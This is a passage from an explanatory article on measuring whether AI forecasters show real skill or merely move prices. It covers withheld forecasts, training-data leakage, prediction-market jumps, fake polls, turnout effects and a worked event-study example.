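The returns also shrank. The *Sharpe ratio*, which divides an investment's average return above a safe asset by its volatility, fell from 6.54 in late 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in early 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that investors were increasingly using language models themselves, which would correct prices sooner. This may explain part of the decline, but the first large drop came almost entirely before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The 2021 figure also covers only three months.

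If this explanation is right, it affects every sealed forecast. Other people's AI advice could move a price before the evaluator starts measuring, which would make the system seem less skilled even though it had not become any worse. The withheld group removes only the influence of that one system's publication, so similar systems that investors use could still affect the price.

In *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026) used old models as a substitute for old forecasts. A *frozen* model is no longer being trained, so its answers should depend only on text from before its cutoff. They had twelve OpenAI models from 2021 to 2025 each rate the outlook for about 7,000 American shares. Shares with better ratings tended to have higher returns over the following month (t = 6.02), and analysts tended to become more positive about them. The link was stronger for companies that many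 analysts follow, which suggests that the models were combining scattered information that investors had not put together.

These ratings are not quite sealed forecasts. Researchers can choose a question's wording after the outcomes are known, which a hash made at the time would have prevented. The public also used some of these models. A model usually comes out months after its training data end, so its users could hardly have affected returns in the first month after the cutoff. But the predictions generally became stronger over longer horizons, which could include months when ChatGPT was giving users similar opinions.

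### When the training data contain the answer

A test on past events works only if the model has no information about the outcomes. *ExAnte* (2025) prompted Claude 3.5 to imagine that it was 30 December 2021 and give Apple's share price a year later. Its answer, $129.93, was exactly right and obviously came from its training data.

Memory can also improve forecasts less visibly. In *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) used Lopez-Lira and Tang's method to have Meta's Llama-3.3 judge headlines, but on dates that its training data could cover. They estimated how familiar each headline was to the model from how well the model could predict its rarest words. A forecast one standard deviation more positive was associated with a next-day return 0.197 percentage points higher, and this difference grew by 0.077 points when the headline was one standard deviation more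 familiar. Familiarity made no significant difference when they tested an older model, Llama-2, on news from after its release.

Even a partial memory of the outcome greatly reduces a forecaster's measured error. Suppose a forecaster with no such memory would give 40% to an event that then happens, for a Brier score of 0.36. If half-remembered news moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, a 75% reduction. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that, in general, when memory closes a fraction w of the gap between forecast and outcome, it removes a fraction w(2 − w) of the error.

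Evaluators often check for leakage by comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie found that four of five leading models failed a version of this check on questions they could not have memorised. Scores decline with time even without leakage, because models have more relevant information about periods close to their cutoff. A sudden drop exactly at the cutoff is better evidence of memorisation. An evaluator can also compare the model with one that was certainly not trained on the answers. Using such methods, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models that had looked suspicious.

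A model's stated training cutoff may also be wrong. In *HindsightBench* (2026), five models could recall outcomes from months that a researcher would have assumed came after the cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) found that search engines also let later information through, even with date limits. It recommends asking about future events and waiting for the answers. Sealed forecasts do this, which is their main advantage over any test on old data.

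### How a withheld forecast gets out

Sealing keeps the outcomes out of the model, but the operator must also keep withheld forecasts from investors. If some investors see them, comparing withheld and published forecasts overstates skill and understates the announcement effect. Suppose a system's picks would gain 0.5% if unseen and 2.5% if published, but leaks give the withheld picks a quarter of the usual boost. The withheld picks then gain 1.0%, so the evaluator estimates twice the system's real skill and an announcement effect of 1.5 percentage points instead of 2.

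The easiest way to get a withheld forecast is to ask the AI that made it. If an operator seals a chatbot's forecast about a company's shares, a user who asks the chatbot whether to buy them may receive the same opinion. Armstrong and O'Rourke warned against a similar mistake, in which people who cannot see one oracle's answer put the same question to a second oracle. The first oracle would then be forecasting a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

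The operator could have the chatbot decline to discuss the prospects of any share whose forecast is withheld until the test ends. Refusing only for those shares would reveal which forecasts were withheld, so the chatbot should also refuse for some other shares chosen at random. This would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download and run.

Staff can also misuse the forecasts, as the leaks from "Heard on the Street" showed. An employee who knows which picks will be published can buy before the followers do and sell to them afterwards. Staff have less incentive to trade on withheld picks, but doing so would contaminate the group used to measure skill. The operator can encrypt the forecasts, run the lottery minutes before publication and forbid staff to trade shares in the companies on the list. The evaluator can look for unusual trading in withheld shares soon after the system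 makes its picks.

Followers' money can bias the comparison between published and withheld forecasts even if no withheld forecast leaks. Viewers of *Mad Money* seemed to divide their money among the evening's picks, so withholding one pick may lead them to put more into the rest. The measured announcement effect would then be larger than if the operator published everything. Withholding a whole day's list at a time reduces this problem but leaves the evaluator with far fewer independent comparisons.

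### The cost of withholding

Withholding a useful warning can do harm, whereas followers lose little from a withheld share tip if most of its gain comes from their own buying. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask an AI about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. In a test that withheld such warnings, the withheld group would consist of cases where the warning could have helped but nobody received it.

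The most careful work on this problem is in medicine. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, studied a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, and fewer of them fall ill. If researchers then update the score using those women's records, it will underestimate the risk. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose choosing some patients at random, treating them without the score, and using their outcomes to update it.

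For about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimated that the best number to hold out was 10,271, or 2.6%. A second method gave 13,313. Under their assumptions about how the score improves with more data, the best number grows with the square root of the population, so four times as many patients would require a holdout group only twice as large. They argue that withholding the score from some patients can be more ethical than having no holdout group, because an inaccurate score would harm everyone who relied on it.

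An operator can exempt urgent warnings from the lottery, but it should define them by subject before the system makes any forecasts. If it exempts forecasts because they look alarming or convincing, the published and withheld groups will no longer be comparable. Exempt warnings also have no withheld group, so the lottery cannot measure their announcement effect.

### Releasing forecasts late

An operator that won't withhold forecasts permanently can seal them and release them all a few days later. For questions settled before the release, sealing works as well as withholding. For a share pick, the return before the release measures skill, and any jump afterwards is a sign of influence.

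Delaying publication can also help separate information from price pressure. In Lopez-Lira and Tang's data, prices absorbed the news within about two days. If the operator releases a pick based on such news on the third day and the stock's price still jumps, followers are probably reacting to the recommendation, because the price already reflects the news.

The main drawback is that the forecasts lose value while followers wait. The portfolio in that study earned 34 basis points on the first day and 19 on the second, so followers who waited a day would have missed 64% of the two-day gain, before trading costs. A delay also gives the evaluator little evidence of skill for forecasts that take months to prove right, since most of the outcome comes after the release. And if every forecast is delayed equally, the evaluator has no unpublished picks to compare with the released ones and must estimate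 normal returns, as in an ordinary event study.

Randomly choosing which picks to delay solves that last problem. The operator could release half of its picks at once and the other half after five trading days. The delayed picks serve as a withheld group for those five days, and followers still receive every forecast eventually.

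## Forecasts of elections, epidemics and other events without a share price

An election happens once, so an evaluator has no long history of daily returns from which to estimate what would have been normal. But many such events have a *prediction market*, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 40 cents therefore implies a probability of roughly 40%. If an AI system publishes a forecast and the price rises to 52 cents, the evaluator can use that 12-cent rise in place of the abnormal return.

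### Measuring the jump in log-odds

The evaluator should measure the rise in *log-odds* instead of cents. For a probability p,

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

This gives −0.405 at 40% and +0.080 at 52%, so the jump is 0.485. A two-cent rise means much more when the event is almost certain than when the price is near 50 cents. Going from 50 to 52 cents adds only 0.080 to the log-odds, while going from 96 to 98 cents adds 0.714, because it halves the chance that the event won't happen. By Bayes' rule, a given piece of evidence adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the starting price. A jump of 0.485 means traders treated the forecast as about 1.6 times as likely to appear if the event was going to happen as if it wasn't.

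Without news, the expected price change should be close to zero. The evaluator can still subtract the change in similar contracts. If contracts on a party's candidates in comparable races gained 0.10 in the same hour, the abnormal jump is 0.385.

The size of the jump also depends on how much the forecast differed from what traders already believed. A forecast of 40% gives traders little reason to move a price of 40 cents. A forecast of 70% is 1.253 above that price in log-odds, so a jump of 0.485 closes 39% of the gap. The average of this percentage over many forecasts measures how closely traders follow the system.

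Log-odds exaggerate small price movements near 0 or 100 cents. When a contract moves from 2 to 3 cents, its log-odds rise by 0.416, although the bid-ask spread could account for the whole move. As with shares, it is safer to use the midpoint between the bid and ask prices, and to leave out contracts below about 5 cents or above 95.

### Narrow windows around central bank announcements

Research on central banks shows how much the length of the event window can matter. Standard economic models predict lower inflation and employment after the US Federal Reserve raises interest rates. Yet professional forecasters, who are surveyed monthly, often raise their forecasts after an unexpected rate increase. Some economists think forecasters infer from the announcement that the economy is stronger than they had realised. Others think the Federal Reserve and the forecasters both reacted to the same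 good news from earlier in the month.

Swanson, Wang and Wu (2025) tested this in *The Effects of Monetary Policy on Macroeconomic Expectations*, using prices from Kalshi, a licensed American prediction market. (A newer version came out in November 2026.) They collected every trade in Kalshi's five busiest types of economic contract from July 2021 to January 2025 and measured how the market's expectations changed on the day of each announcement. An unexpected increase of 0.1 percentage points in short-term interest rates lowered the inflation traders expected in later months by about 0.08 points a month. The puzzling positive response largely disappeared, although it remained in some results for the release of the central bank's meeting minutes.

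The same mistake is easy to make with AI forecasts, because a system with search tools reacts to the same news as traders do. Over a week, the price will appear to follow the system's forecasts even if no trader has read them. A one-day window was short enough for the Federal Reserve because its announcements are often the main economic news of the day. That is rarely true of an AI forecast, so the evaluator should compare prices a few minutes before publication with prices perhaps an hour after it.

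In May 2022, traders in one of the study's contracts saw about a 10% chance that the Federal Reserve's rate would be above 2.25% by the end of July. After an unusually large increase on 15 June, they put it at about 80%. Prices moved sharply within minutes of the announcement, but an evaluator who used a window starting in May would also count everything traders had learned in the weeks before it.

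Very short windows need frequent trades, which many contracts lack. On days when they traded, Kalshi's contracts on the Federal Reserve's rate averaged about six trades each, with a median of two, so the last price before a forecast could easily be several hours old. A few large movements can also dominate the results. Because of two speeches by the Federal Reserve's chair, Swanson and colleagues estimated that expected economic growth falls by 14 percentage points for each point added to interest rates, a figure they consider probably too large. An evaluator of AI forecasts should check that the average jump still appears after removing the one or two largest cases.

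### Moving the price and moving the event

A forecaster of a share is trying to predict its price. An election has a result as well as a betting price. A forecast may move the betting price, or it may affect the result, for example by changing who votes.

A system gains by pushing up the betting price on an election if it earns trading profits or if an evaluator scores it against next week's price. If it is instead scored on the election result, for example with a Brier score, it gains nothing by pushing up the price unless the price affects the election.

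Fake polls show the influence on prices clearly because their invented numbers contain no information about voters. In July 2017, an unknown firm called Delphi Analytica released a poll of a hypothetical Senate race in Michigan, in which the musician Kid Rock led the sitting senator, Debbie Stabenow, by 30% to 26%. The journalist Harry Enten investigated and told Michigan Public (2017) that the poll was fake. According to Enten's article, quoted in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, a contract on Stabenow's re-election at the betting site PredictIt fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 and finished the day at 70. In log-odds, the price fell by 0.73 and recovered 43% of that by the close.

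The poll may also have influenced the event. Kid Rock shared it and soon afterwards promised to take a "hard look" at running. If a fake poll had brought a popular opponent into the race, a lower price for Stabenow would have been partly right.

A more recent hoax had a smaller effect. In August 2026, a firm called Median Strategies posted invented polls of three races. *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) reported that the price of a Kalshi contract on Karen Bass winning re-election as mayor of Los Angeles rose from about 63 to 65 cents within fifteen minutes, an increase of 0.09 in log-odds. Trading had been thin, and a typical trade that week was below $10. The fake polls in Wisconsin and Nevada did not noticeably move prices. The difference may be that Bass herself had shared the Los Angeles poll on social media.

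Kalshi presents the episode as evidence that traders filter out bad information. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) also cites a Kalshi study of a trader who put more than a million dollars on another Los Angeles candidate and moved the odds for only nine seconds. Kalshi has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the example comes from a market that attracts large sums.

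A randomised experiment found much longer effects in small markets. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, studied 817 markets on the website Manifold. They randomly assigned each market to a bet that raised the price by 5 percentage points, a bet that lowered it by 5, or no bet. Other traders partly reversed the changes, mostly in the first week, but the effects were still visible after 60 days. They faded faster in markets with more traders and more activity, and where another forecasting site covered the same question.

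On average, only 27 people had traded in each market, and users mostly played for a currency they could convert into charitable donations. But a follow-up experiment with a currency convertible into dollars had broadly similar results. Traders' caution can explain the persistence. In a simulation with 11 cautious traders who learned nothing from the price, the price returned only about 40% of the way, because each trader would risk only a limited amount on correcting it.

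These bets moved prices without adding any information, yet part of their effect lasted for two months. Anyone applying a reversal test like those used for shares would have mistaken that part for information.

Mistakes by real forecasters can also show whether traders follow them. On election night in 2018, the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives because of an error in how its model handled partial vote counts. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) reports that PredictIt's price for the Republicans then rose above 50 cents and US government bond yields rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Many people had already voted, so the forecast had little chance to affect the result. But the traders may have misread the same early counts without looking at the forecast.

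An evaluator can use an AI system's errors in the same way. If a software fault makes a system publish 80% instead of the 30% it calculated, and the fault is unrelated to the event, any jump in the price must come from the system's influence.

### Checking prices against results

Unlike shares, prediction market contracts end, and each pays either $1 or nothing, so the evaluator eventually finds out whether the prices were right.

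Suppose an AI system's forecasts lift the prices of many contracts from 40 to 52 cents. If 52% of the events happen, the new prices were right and the jump was justified. If only 40% happen, the whole jump was price pressure. In general,

share of the jump that was price pressure = (price after − rate of events) / (price after − price before)

If 46% of the events happen, the share is (52 − 46)/(52 − 40), or half.

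Real contracts start at different prices, and some forecasts lower them. The evaluator can combine all of these by fitting

log-odds of the event = log-odds of the price before + θ × jump

A θ of 1 means that the jumps were justified on average, and a θ of 0 means that they were pure price pressure. If θ is above 1, traders moved the price too little. As with shares, the evaluator has to choose in advance when to read the price after the jump. In the Michigan case, the price would be 63 or 70 cents depending on that choice.

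A single result provides very little evidence about which probability was right. Stabenow won in 2018, but a win was only 1.24 times as likely if her true chance was 78% as if it was 63%. With jumps from 40 to 52 cents, an evaluator needs about 135 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting that the entire jump was price pressure, and about 540 if half of it was. For jumps from 63 to 65 cents, like the one in Los Angeles, detecting even pure price pressure takes about 4,500 questions. Thirty Senate races on one night do not count as thirty independent questions, because the polls can be wrong in the same direction in all of them.

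Market prices may be slightly wrong even when nobody publishes a forecast. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms, which found that events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but with systematic errors in some important areas. Axios' *Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper* (2026) mentions research that found a *favourite–longshot bias* on Kalshi, in which traders pay too much for unlikely outcomes. If contracts at 10 cents normally pay out only 8% of the time, a forecast that lifts a price to 10 cents will seem to have caused 2 points of price pressure even if traders responded to it sensibly. The evaluator should therefore compare the results with those of contracts that traded at the same price when the system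 had published nothing.

### Why a self-fulfilling forecast passes

The calibration test cannot show whether a forecast changed the event. The table gives four hypothetical cases in which a forecast raises the price from 40 to 52 cents.

| What the forecast did | Chance of the event if withheld | Chance once published | Result of the calibration test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave traders accurate information | 52% | 52% | Jump justified |
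| Moved only the price | 40% | 40% | Price pressure |
| Made the event more likely | 40% | 52% | Jump justified |
| Led people to prevent the event | 52% | 40% | Price pressure |

The test gives a self-fulfilling forecast the same result as an informative one. Traders may have been right to buy if they realised that the forecast would bring the candidate more donations. The test also gives a successful warning the same result as a baseless rumour, unless traders foresaw that people would act on the warning. Adding more questions would not help, because the test does not use the probability that the event would have happened if the operator had withheld the forecast. The operator could estimate that probability by withholding some forecasts at random.

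A forecaster who moves the price can also affect the event. A candidate whose price rises from 40 to 52 cents may start to look worth supporting. *Why polling chaos could create big problems for American politics* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that misleading polls affected donors' actions and news coverage in the 2026 primaries, and that betting sites have more impact on races than before.

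### Election forecasts and turnout

The best-studied way a forecast can change an election is by affecting turnout, because people who think the result is certain have less reason to vote.

Westwood and colleagues tested this with a game that 1,171 people played online for five rounds. Each player started with $15 and was randomly assigned to one of two teams. Voting cost $1, and players understood that it made their team more likely to win. Members of the winning team gained $2 and members of the losing team lost $2. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw a forecast that gave a probability of winning and a share of the vote, each chosen at random.

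Players voted less often as the probability moved away from 50%. A 70% chance of winning lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points compared with even odds (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and a 90% chance lowered it by 6.9 points. The predicted share of the vote had no detectable effect.

Lower turnout changes the winner only if one side loses more voters than the other. If 51% of a country supports the leader of two candidates and 60% of each side votes, a forecast that lowers turnout among the leader's supporters alone by 3.4 points cuts the leader's share to 49.5%, and the rival wins. An equal drop on both sides leaves the leader at 51%. In the game, Westwood and colleagues found no evidence that teams that were ahead responded differently from teams that were behind. Their argument that forecasts may have hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016 therefore depends on Democrats having seen more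 of them. They found that the audiences of the main forecasting websites leaned left, but that alone doesn't establish that the forecasts changed the result.

Experiments in real elections give less reason to expect polls to affect turnout. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) showed voters polls that suggested either a close race or a comfortable lead. The polls changed voters' beliefs about how close the race was, but not their turnout. A much larger experiment during the 2014 elections for state governors also found little relationship between polls and turnout.

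The findings may be compatible, because the evidence from real elections concerns polls, while in the game only probabilities had an effect. In a separate survey experiment with 4,151 people, Westwood and colleagues gave a candidate in the same hypothetical race either a predicted 55% of the vote or an 87% chance of winning. People who saw the share expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while those who saw the probability expected 64.6%. AI forecasters usually publish probabilities, so the effect of polls may be a poor guide to theirs. But the game left out civic duty and habit, which lead many people to vote however certain the result looks.

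### Epidemic forecasts

Epidemic forecasts tend to be self-defeating because people use them to prevent what they predict. In the summer of 2014, one widely noticed forecast put the number of Ebola cases at up to 1.4 million by early 2015. It proved far too high, but *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* quotes a later account that credits it with helping to trigger the international response. The forecast assumed no further intervention, so comparing it with the actual number of cases doesn't test what was predicted. Epidemic forecasters therefore do better to state such conditions as part of the forecast.

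In the earlier example of officials who order distancing whenever the forecast is above 50%, no forecast could be correct. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2026) gives a less extreme example with the same threshold, in which an event has an 80% chance if nobody intervenes and a 25% chance if somebody does. If a system correctly works out the 80% and publishes it, the forecast triggers the intervention and the event happens only 25% of the time. The calibration test would put this forecast in the same class as the baseless rumours.

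Short horizons limit this feedback. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined forecasts from many research teams, concentrated on the next four weeks. Deaths from Covid-19 typically came about three weeks after infection, so most people who would die in the next two weeks were already infected when a forecast came out. A lockdown that began the next day could do little to change the number of deaths in those two weeks. Short horizons protect forecasts of reported cases less, because a frightening forecast can lead more people to get tested within days.

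An evaluator could score an AI system's short-range forecasts, which leave people too little time to change the outcome, separately from its longer-range ones. If its two-week forecasts of deaths in an epidemic are accurate but its eight-week forecasts are too high whenever they predict many deaths, people may have acted on the eight-week forecasts and prevented some of those deaths. The eight-week forecasts may also be less accurate because eight weeks ahead is harder to predict than two. The two-week forecasts are a fairer test of skill, though they cover only the part of the epidemic that governments can no longer affect.

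### Comparing places and groups

Many events have no prediction market, and no market can reveal whether a forecast changed the event. In both cases, the evaluator can compare places or groups that saw the forecast with similar ones that didn't:

effect = (change where people saw it) − (change where they didn't)

Suppose turnout falls from 62% to 58% in towns where a local news service publishes an AI election forecast, and from 61% to 60% in similar towns where it doesn't. The estimated effect of publishing the forecast on turnout is −4 − (−1) = −3 percentage points.

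Some French overseas territories used to vote after exit polls from the mainland had come out. Westwood and colleagues cite a study that used a voting reform to estimate the effect and found that turnout was 12 percentage points lower in territories that voted after the polls' release. That is a large effect, but an exit poll leaves much less doubt about the winner than a forecast made weeks before the election.

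Such a comparison is credible when the reason some places saw the forecast has nothing to do with the outcome. A voting timetable meets that condition fairly well, but a town's interest in politics does not, because interested towns would have had different turnout anyway. Outcomes in the two groups should also have moved in parallel in earlier elections, and there must be enough places to compare. With three places in each group, the most extreme ranking would occur by chance one time in 20, so even a perfect separation is weak evidence.

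Forecasts also spread to the comparison towns through friends and national television, which makes the estimated effect too small. This is a serious problem for a chatbot that anyone can ask, and in an epidemic, infections also cross borders. A forecasting service that reaches different regions on different dates for technical reasons, or works in only one of a country's languages, would offer a better opportunity to measure the effect.

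If the operator cooperates, it can send the forecast to randomly chosen people, but the evaluator must allow for those who never read it. If only one recipient in five reads it, an effect of 3.4 points among readers becomes about 0.7 points across the whole group, and detecting it takes 25 times as many people as it would if everyone read the forecast. Field experiments on turnout have had this problem. Westwood and colleagues describe one that found an effect among people who heard by telephone that a race was close, while postcards with such messages had no detectable effect.

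Asking people what they would do after seeing a forecast is cheaper, but it probably exaggerates the effect. In *Information Treatments, Hypotheticals, and Event Studies*, Binder, Georgarakos and colleagues (2026) studied the Federal Reserve's September 2025 rate cut by asking people about hypothetical cuts, telling randomly chosen people about the real one, and comparing expectations before and after the announcement. The effects went in the same direction under all three methods, but the hypothetical questions gave substantially larger estimates. The gap shrank when the researchers looked only at people who hadn't known about the cut before being told, and at people who knew about it by the second survey. An evaluator of an AI forecast should likewise record who had already seen it, since showing it to them again will have little effect.

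## A complete evaluation worked through with numbers

This invented example combines several of these methods. An AI with a large following picks ten small companies every Monday for 20 weeks. The operator seals each list before the market closes. A lottery then chooses five of the ten picks, and the operator publishes those five that evening, so followers can first buy on Tuesday (day 1). The evaluator tracks all 200 picks for 40 trading days and subtracts the return on matched shares from each pick's return.

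| Average abnormal return | Days 1–2 | Days 3–40 | All 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 published picks | +3.0% | −2.2% | +0.8% |
| 100 withheld picks | +0.1% | +0.5% | +0.6% |
| Difference (points) | +2.9 | −2.7 | +0.2 |

The withheld picks gained 0.6% without anyone acting on them, and this gain is the estimate of the system's forecasting skill. After two days, the published picks had gained 3.0% and the withheld picks 0.1%, so the initial announcement effect is 2.9 percentage points. Followers who bought at the close of day 2 had lost 2.2% by day 40.

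By then the published picks led by only 0.2 points, so 93% of the announcement effect had faded. An outsider tracking only the published picks would have seen them lose 73% of their jump (2.2/3.0), a lower figure because good news was partly holding those prices up.

An operator would prefer to advertise the two-day record. If returns follow a bell curve and each share's unexplained return has a standard deviation of 2% a day, about 86% of the published picks would be ahead of similar shares after two days. Only about 52% of the withheld picks would be ahead after 40 days.

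### How certain each result is

As in an ordinary event study, the standard errors below assume that the picks are independent. If s = 2% × √L is the standard deviation of one pick's unexplained return over L days, the number of picks needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the 5% significance level is

n = 7.85 × s²/d²

The 7.85 is the square of 1.960 + 0.842, the z-values for 5% significance and 80% power. A comparison between two equal groups needs twice as many picks in each group as a test of a single group.

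| Result | Estimate | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | Picks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial announcement effect | 2.9 points | 0.40 | 2.1 to 3.7 | 15 in each group |
| Return for followers who buy after day 2 | −2.2% | 1.23 | −4.6 to 0.2 | 250 published |
| Change in the announcement effect after day 2 | −2.7 points | 1.74 | −6.1 to 0.7 | 330 in each group |
| Forecasting skill | 0.6% | 1.26 | −1.9 to 3.1 | 3,500 withheld |

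The evaluator can be confident that publication moved prices, but can conclude almost nothing about skill. If the system's true skill is 0.6%, an evaluation of this size has about an 8% chance of detecting it. Collecting 3,500 withheld picks at five a week would take more than 13 years, and the operator would have replaced the model many times by then.

Detecting influence takes far fewer picks than detecting skill. The initial effect is 4.8 times as large as the skill, which divides the number of picks needed by 23. It also shows up within two days instead of 40, which divides the number by another 20. Detecting influence requires two groups, but that only doubles the number.

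The skill estimate is less precise when picks share dates. Suppose all the picks covered the same 40 days, and the abnormal returns of any two had a correlation of just 0.02. The standard error of the skill estimate could then never fall below about 1.8%, however many picks the system made. The estimate of the announcement effect is largely unaffected, because the published and withheld picks share the same movements, and subtracting one group from the other removes them. EventStudyTools, a website about these methods, lists ignoring this kind of correlation as a leading reason why long-run studies find effects that don't exist.

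Finance researchers had the same problem decades ago. Kothari and Warner (1997), in *Measuring long-horizon security price performance*, simulated studies lasting several years and found that tests that should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time sometimes did so more than 30% of the time. In a later survey, *Econometrics of Event Studies*, they judged short-horizon methods "quite reliable" but still found serious limitations in long-horizon ones.

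The operator could withhold most of the picks. If it published 20 of the 200 and withheld 180, the standard error of the initial effect would be 0.67 points, which is still small enough to detect a jump of 2.9. The standard error of the skill estimate would fall to 0.94%, but that is still larger than the skill being measured. Followers also may not pay for a service that withholds nine picks in ten.

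A system whose skill can be detected quickly is a better candidate. In *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026), an AI agent scored shares each day without access to later information. Trading costs averaged 1.6 basis points (0.016%) a trade, which was less than a tenth of the strategy's daily abnormal return, so the return must have exceeded 0.16%. About 1,200 independent one-day picks would be enough to detect a gain of that size.

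Other AI traders have shown no such ability. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) tested agents that traded around earnings reports and bad news, and none made money reliably on tests that their training data could not have contaminated. Telling a Gemini-based agent the company's name raised its abnormal return per announcement by 30.3 basis points for announcements before the model's training cutoff and lowered it by 22.0 for later ones.

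Most of those agents followed a very simple rule, such as buying after almost every fall in price. A withheld group would not expose this, because a simple rule can earn a gain without any insight into particular companies. The evaluator should therefore run the obvious rules alongside the AI. The paper also recommends measuring each trade against that day's average for all the shares the agent could have chosen.

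### Matching patterns to verdicts

The table assumes that the evaluator has enough picks to tell a gain from no gain.

| Published picks at first | Published picks later | Withheld picks over the whole period | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | Fall all the way back | No gain | Influence without skill |
| Jump | Fall part of the way back | Gain less than the jump | Influence and some skill |
| Jump | Stay up | Slowly gain as much | Skill; publication only moved the price sooner |
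| Jump | Stay up | No gain | Lasting influence: followers are still buying, or publication changed the company |
| Jump | Fall below the starting price | Fall | Influence, with picks worse than chance |
| Jump | Any pattern | Jump about as much | Unclear: same-day news, a leak, other AIs' advice or the operator's own trades |
| No jump | Rise slowly | Rise as much | Skill without influence, or a benchmark that is too low |
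| No jump | No gain | No gain | No sign of either |

An outsider with no withheld group has only the first two columns, so they cannot tell whether a lasting jump came from skill or lasting influence.

The estimates in the invented evaluation suggest that the system has influence and some skill. But the confidence interval for the withheld picks' gain runs from a loss to a gain at least as large as the jump, so the data are compatible with most of the rows that begin with a jump. It would be accurate to report that the system moves prices and that its skill is unknown.

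Coleman, Merkley and Pacelli examined about 75,000 reports from seven "robo-analyst" firms, whose programs recommend shares with some help from human analysts. Their summary, *Man versus Machine* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020), reports that prices did not react significantly when the recommendations came out but rose slowly afterwards. Portfolios built from the buy recommendations earned abnormal returns of 6.4% to 6.9% a year, compared with 1.2% to 1.7% for those of traditional analysts.

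That looks like skill that investors had overlooked. However, shares that the programs rated as sells also tended to beat the benchmark, so the benchmark may have been too low for the kinds of company the programs covered. If the whole gain of about 1.1% over 40 trading days was skill, an evaluator would need roughly 1,100 withheld picks to detect it.

### The nearest thing to a real case

Nobody appears to have published a controlled event study of a named AI forecaster's public calls. The closest substitute is rough evidence about aixbt, an AI account on X that posts about cryptocurrencies. Khemani (2025), in *Analyzing the performance, technical features and potential value accumulation path*, reports that it gained over 300,000 followers in less than three months. Prices surged after its posts, especially for AI-related tokens with a total value below $100 million, and most returned to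 "normal trading patterns" within hours. That could mean prices fell back, or only that the burst of trading ended.

One token, PIPPIN, rose more than 600% after an aixbt post. PIPPIN's founder had recently announced a new software framework, so the post may have spread real news, attracted buyers, or both.

According to BeInCrypto's *AI Agent AiXBT Shilled 416 Tokens With a 48% Win Rate*, AiXBT's picks returned 19% on average. Fewer than half of them gained, so large gains on a minority must have produced that average. A 19% return would also be poor if similar tokens had gained 25% over the same days. And the AI may not be solely responsible for the record because, as Khemani points out, the developers control the data it reads and could favour projects that pay them.

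Research on human influencers gives reason to expect later losses. In a study described by the Kelley School of Business, someone who bought small tokens on the day an influencer tweeted about them would have lost an estimated 7.9% after 30 days. Returns were worse when the influencers were self-described experts, and worse still when those experts had more followers.

### How an operator could inflate the results

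The simplest trick is to pick thinly traded assets, whose prices a few followers can move a long way. In a study of penny stocks summarised by CXO Advisory, prices rose with surges of Twitter mentions and then reversed. Five clusters of users appeared to be driving the surges through fake accounts. In cryptocurrency, *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) found that tokens linked to AI investment agents had fallen by 93% on average, and that early buyers had profited at the expense of later ones.

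To prevent this, the operator should commit before the first pick to a list of eligible shares with a minimum daily trading volume. The evaluator should also report returns at prices followers could actually get. If buyers must pay $10.20 and sellers receive only $9.80, a follower who buys and sells loses 3.9% even if neither price changes, far more than a 0.6% return from skill could offset.

Choosing the horizon afterwards can make even the withheld picks look better than they are. With no skill, 100 picks would show an average gain of about 0.9% at the best of the 40 possible end dates. Evaluators can avoid this by naming one end date in advance.

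The time at which each return starts also matters. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* explains that a backtest matching news to prices by date alone can credit an agent with the whole reaction to an evening announcement, even though the price has already moved by the next opening. An operator could exploit this by sealing a list after the evening news and measuring returns from that afternoon's close. Time-stamps accurate to the minute prevent this if each return starts from the first price available after the operator seals the list.

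Operators can also discard bad records. If an operator secretly ran 20 versions of a system with no skill, each making 100 withheld picks, the best version would show an average gain of about 2.4%. Discarding a bad record need not be dishonest. In an openly reported experiment with very small companies, described in HackerNoon's *Can ChatGPT Outperform the Market?*, DeepSeek was down 18% after a week and ChatGPT was up nearly 7%. The experimenter then dropped DeepSeek. A reader who followed only ChatGPT's portfolio would have missed that the two together had lost about 6%.

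Success stories about AI forecasters need the same caution. One startup founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and another claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Profits from private bets are better evidence of skill than gains on public tips, since no followers are pushing the price up. But founders who lost money are less likely to talk about it at a conference. An operator should therefore register every version of its AI before the test, and accept the worst return in that week's list as the score for any pick it doesn't reveal.

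### Trading against followers

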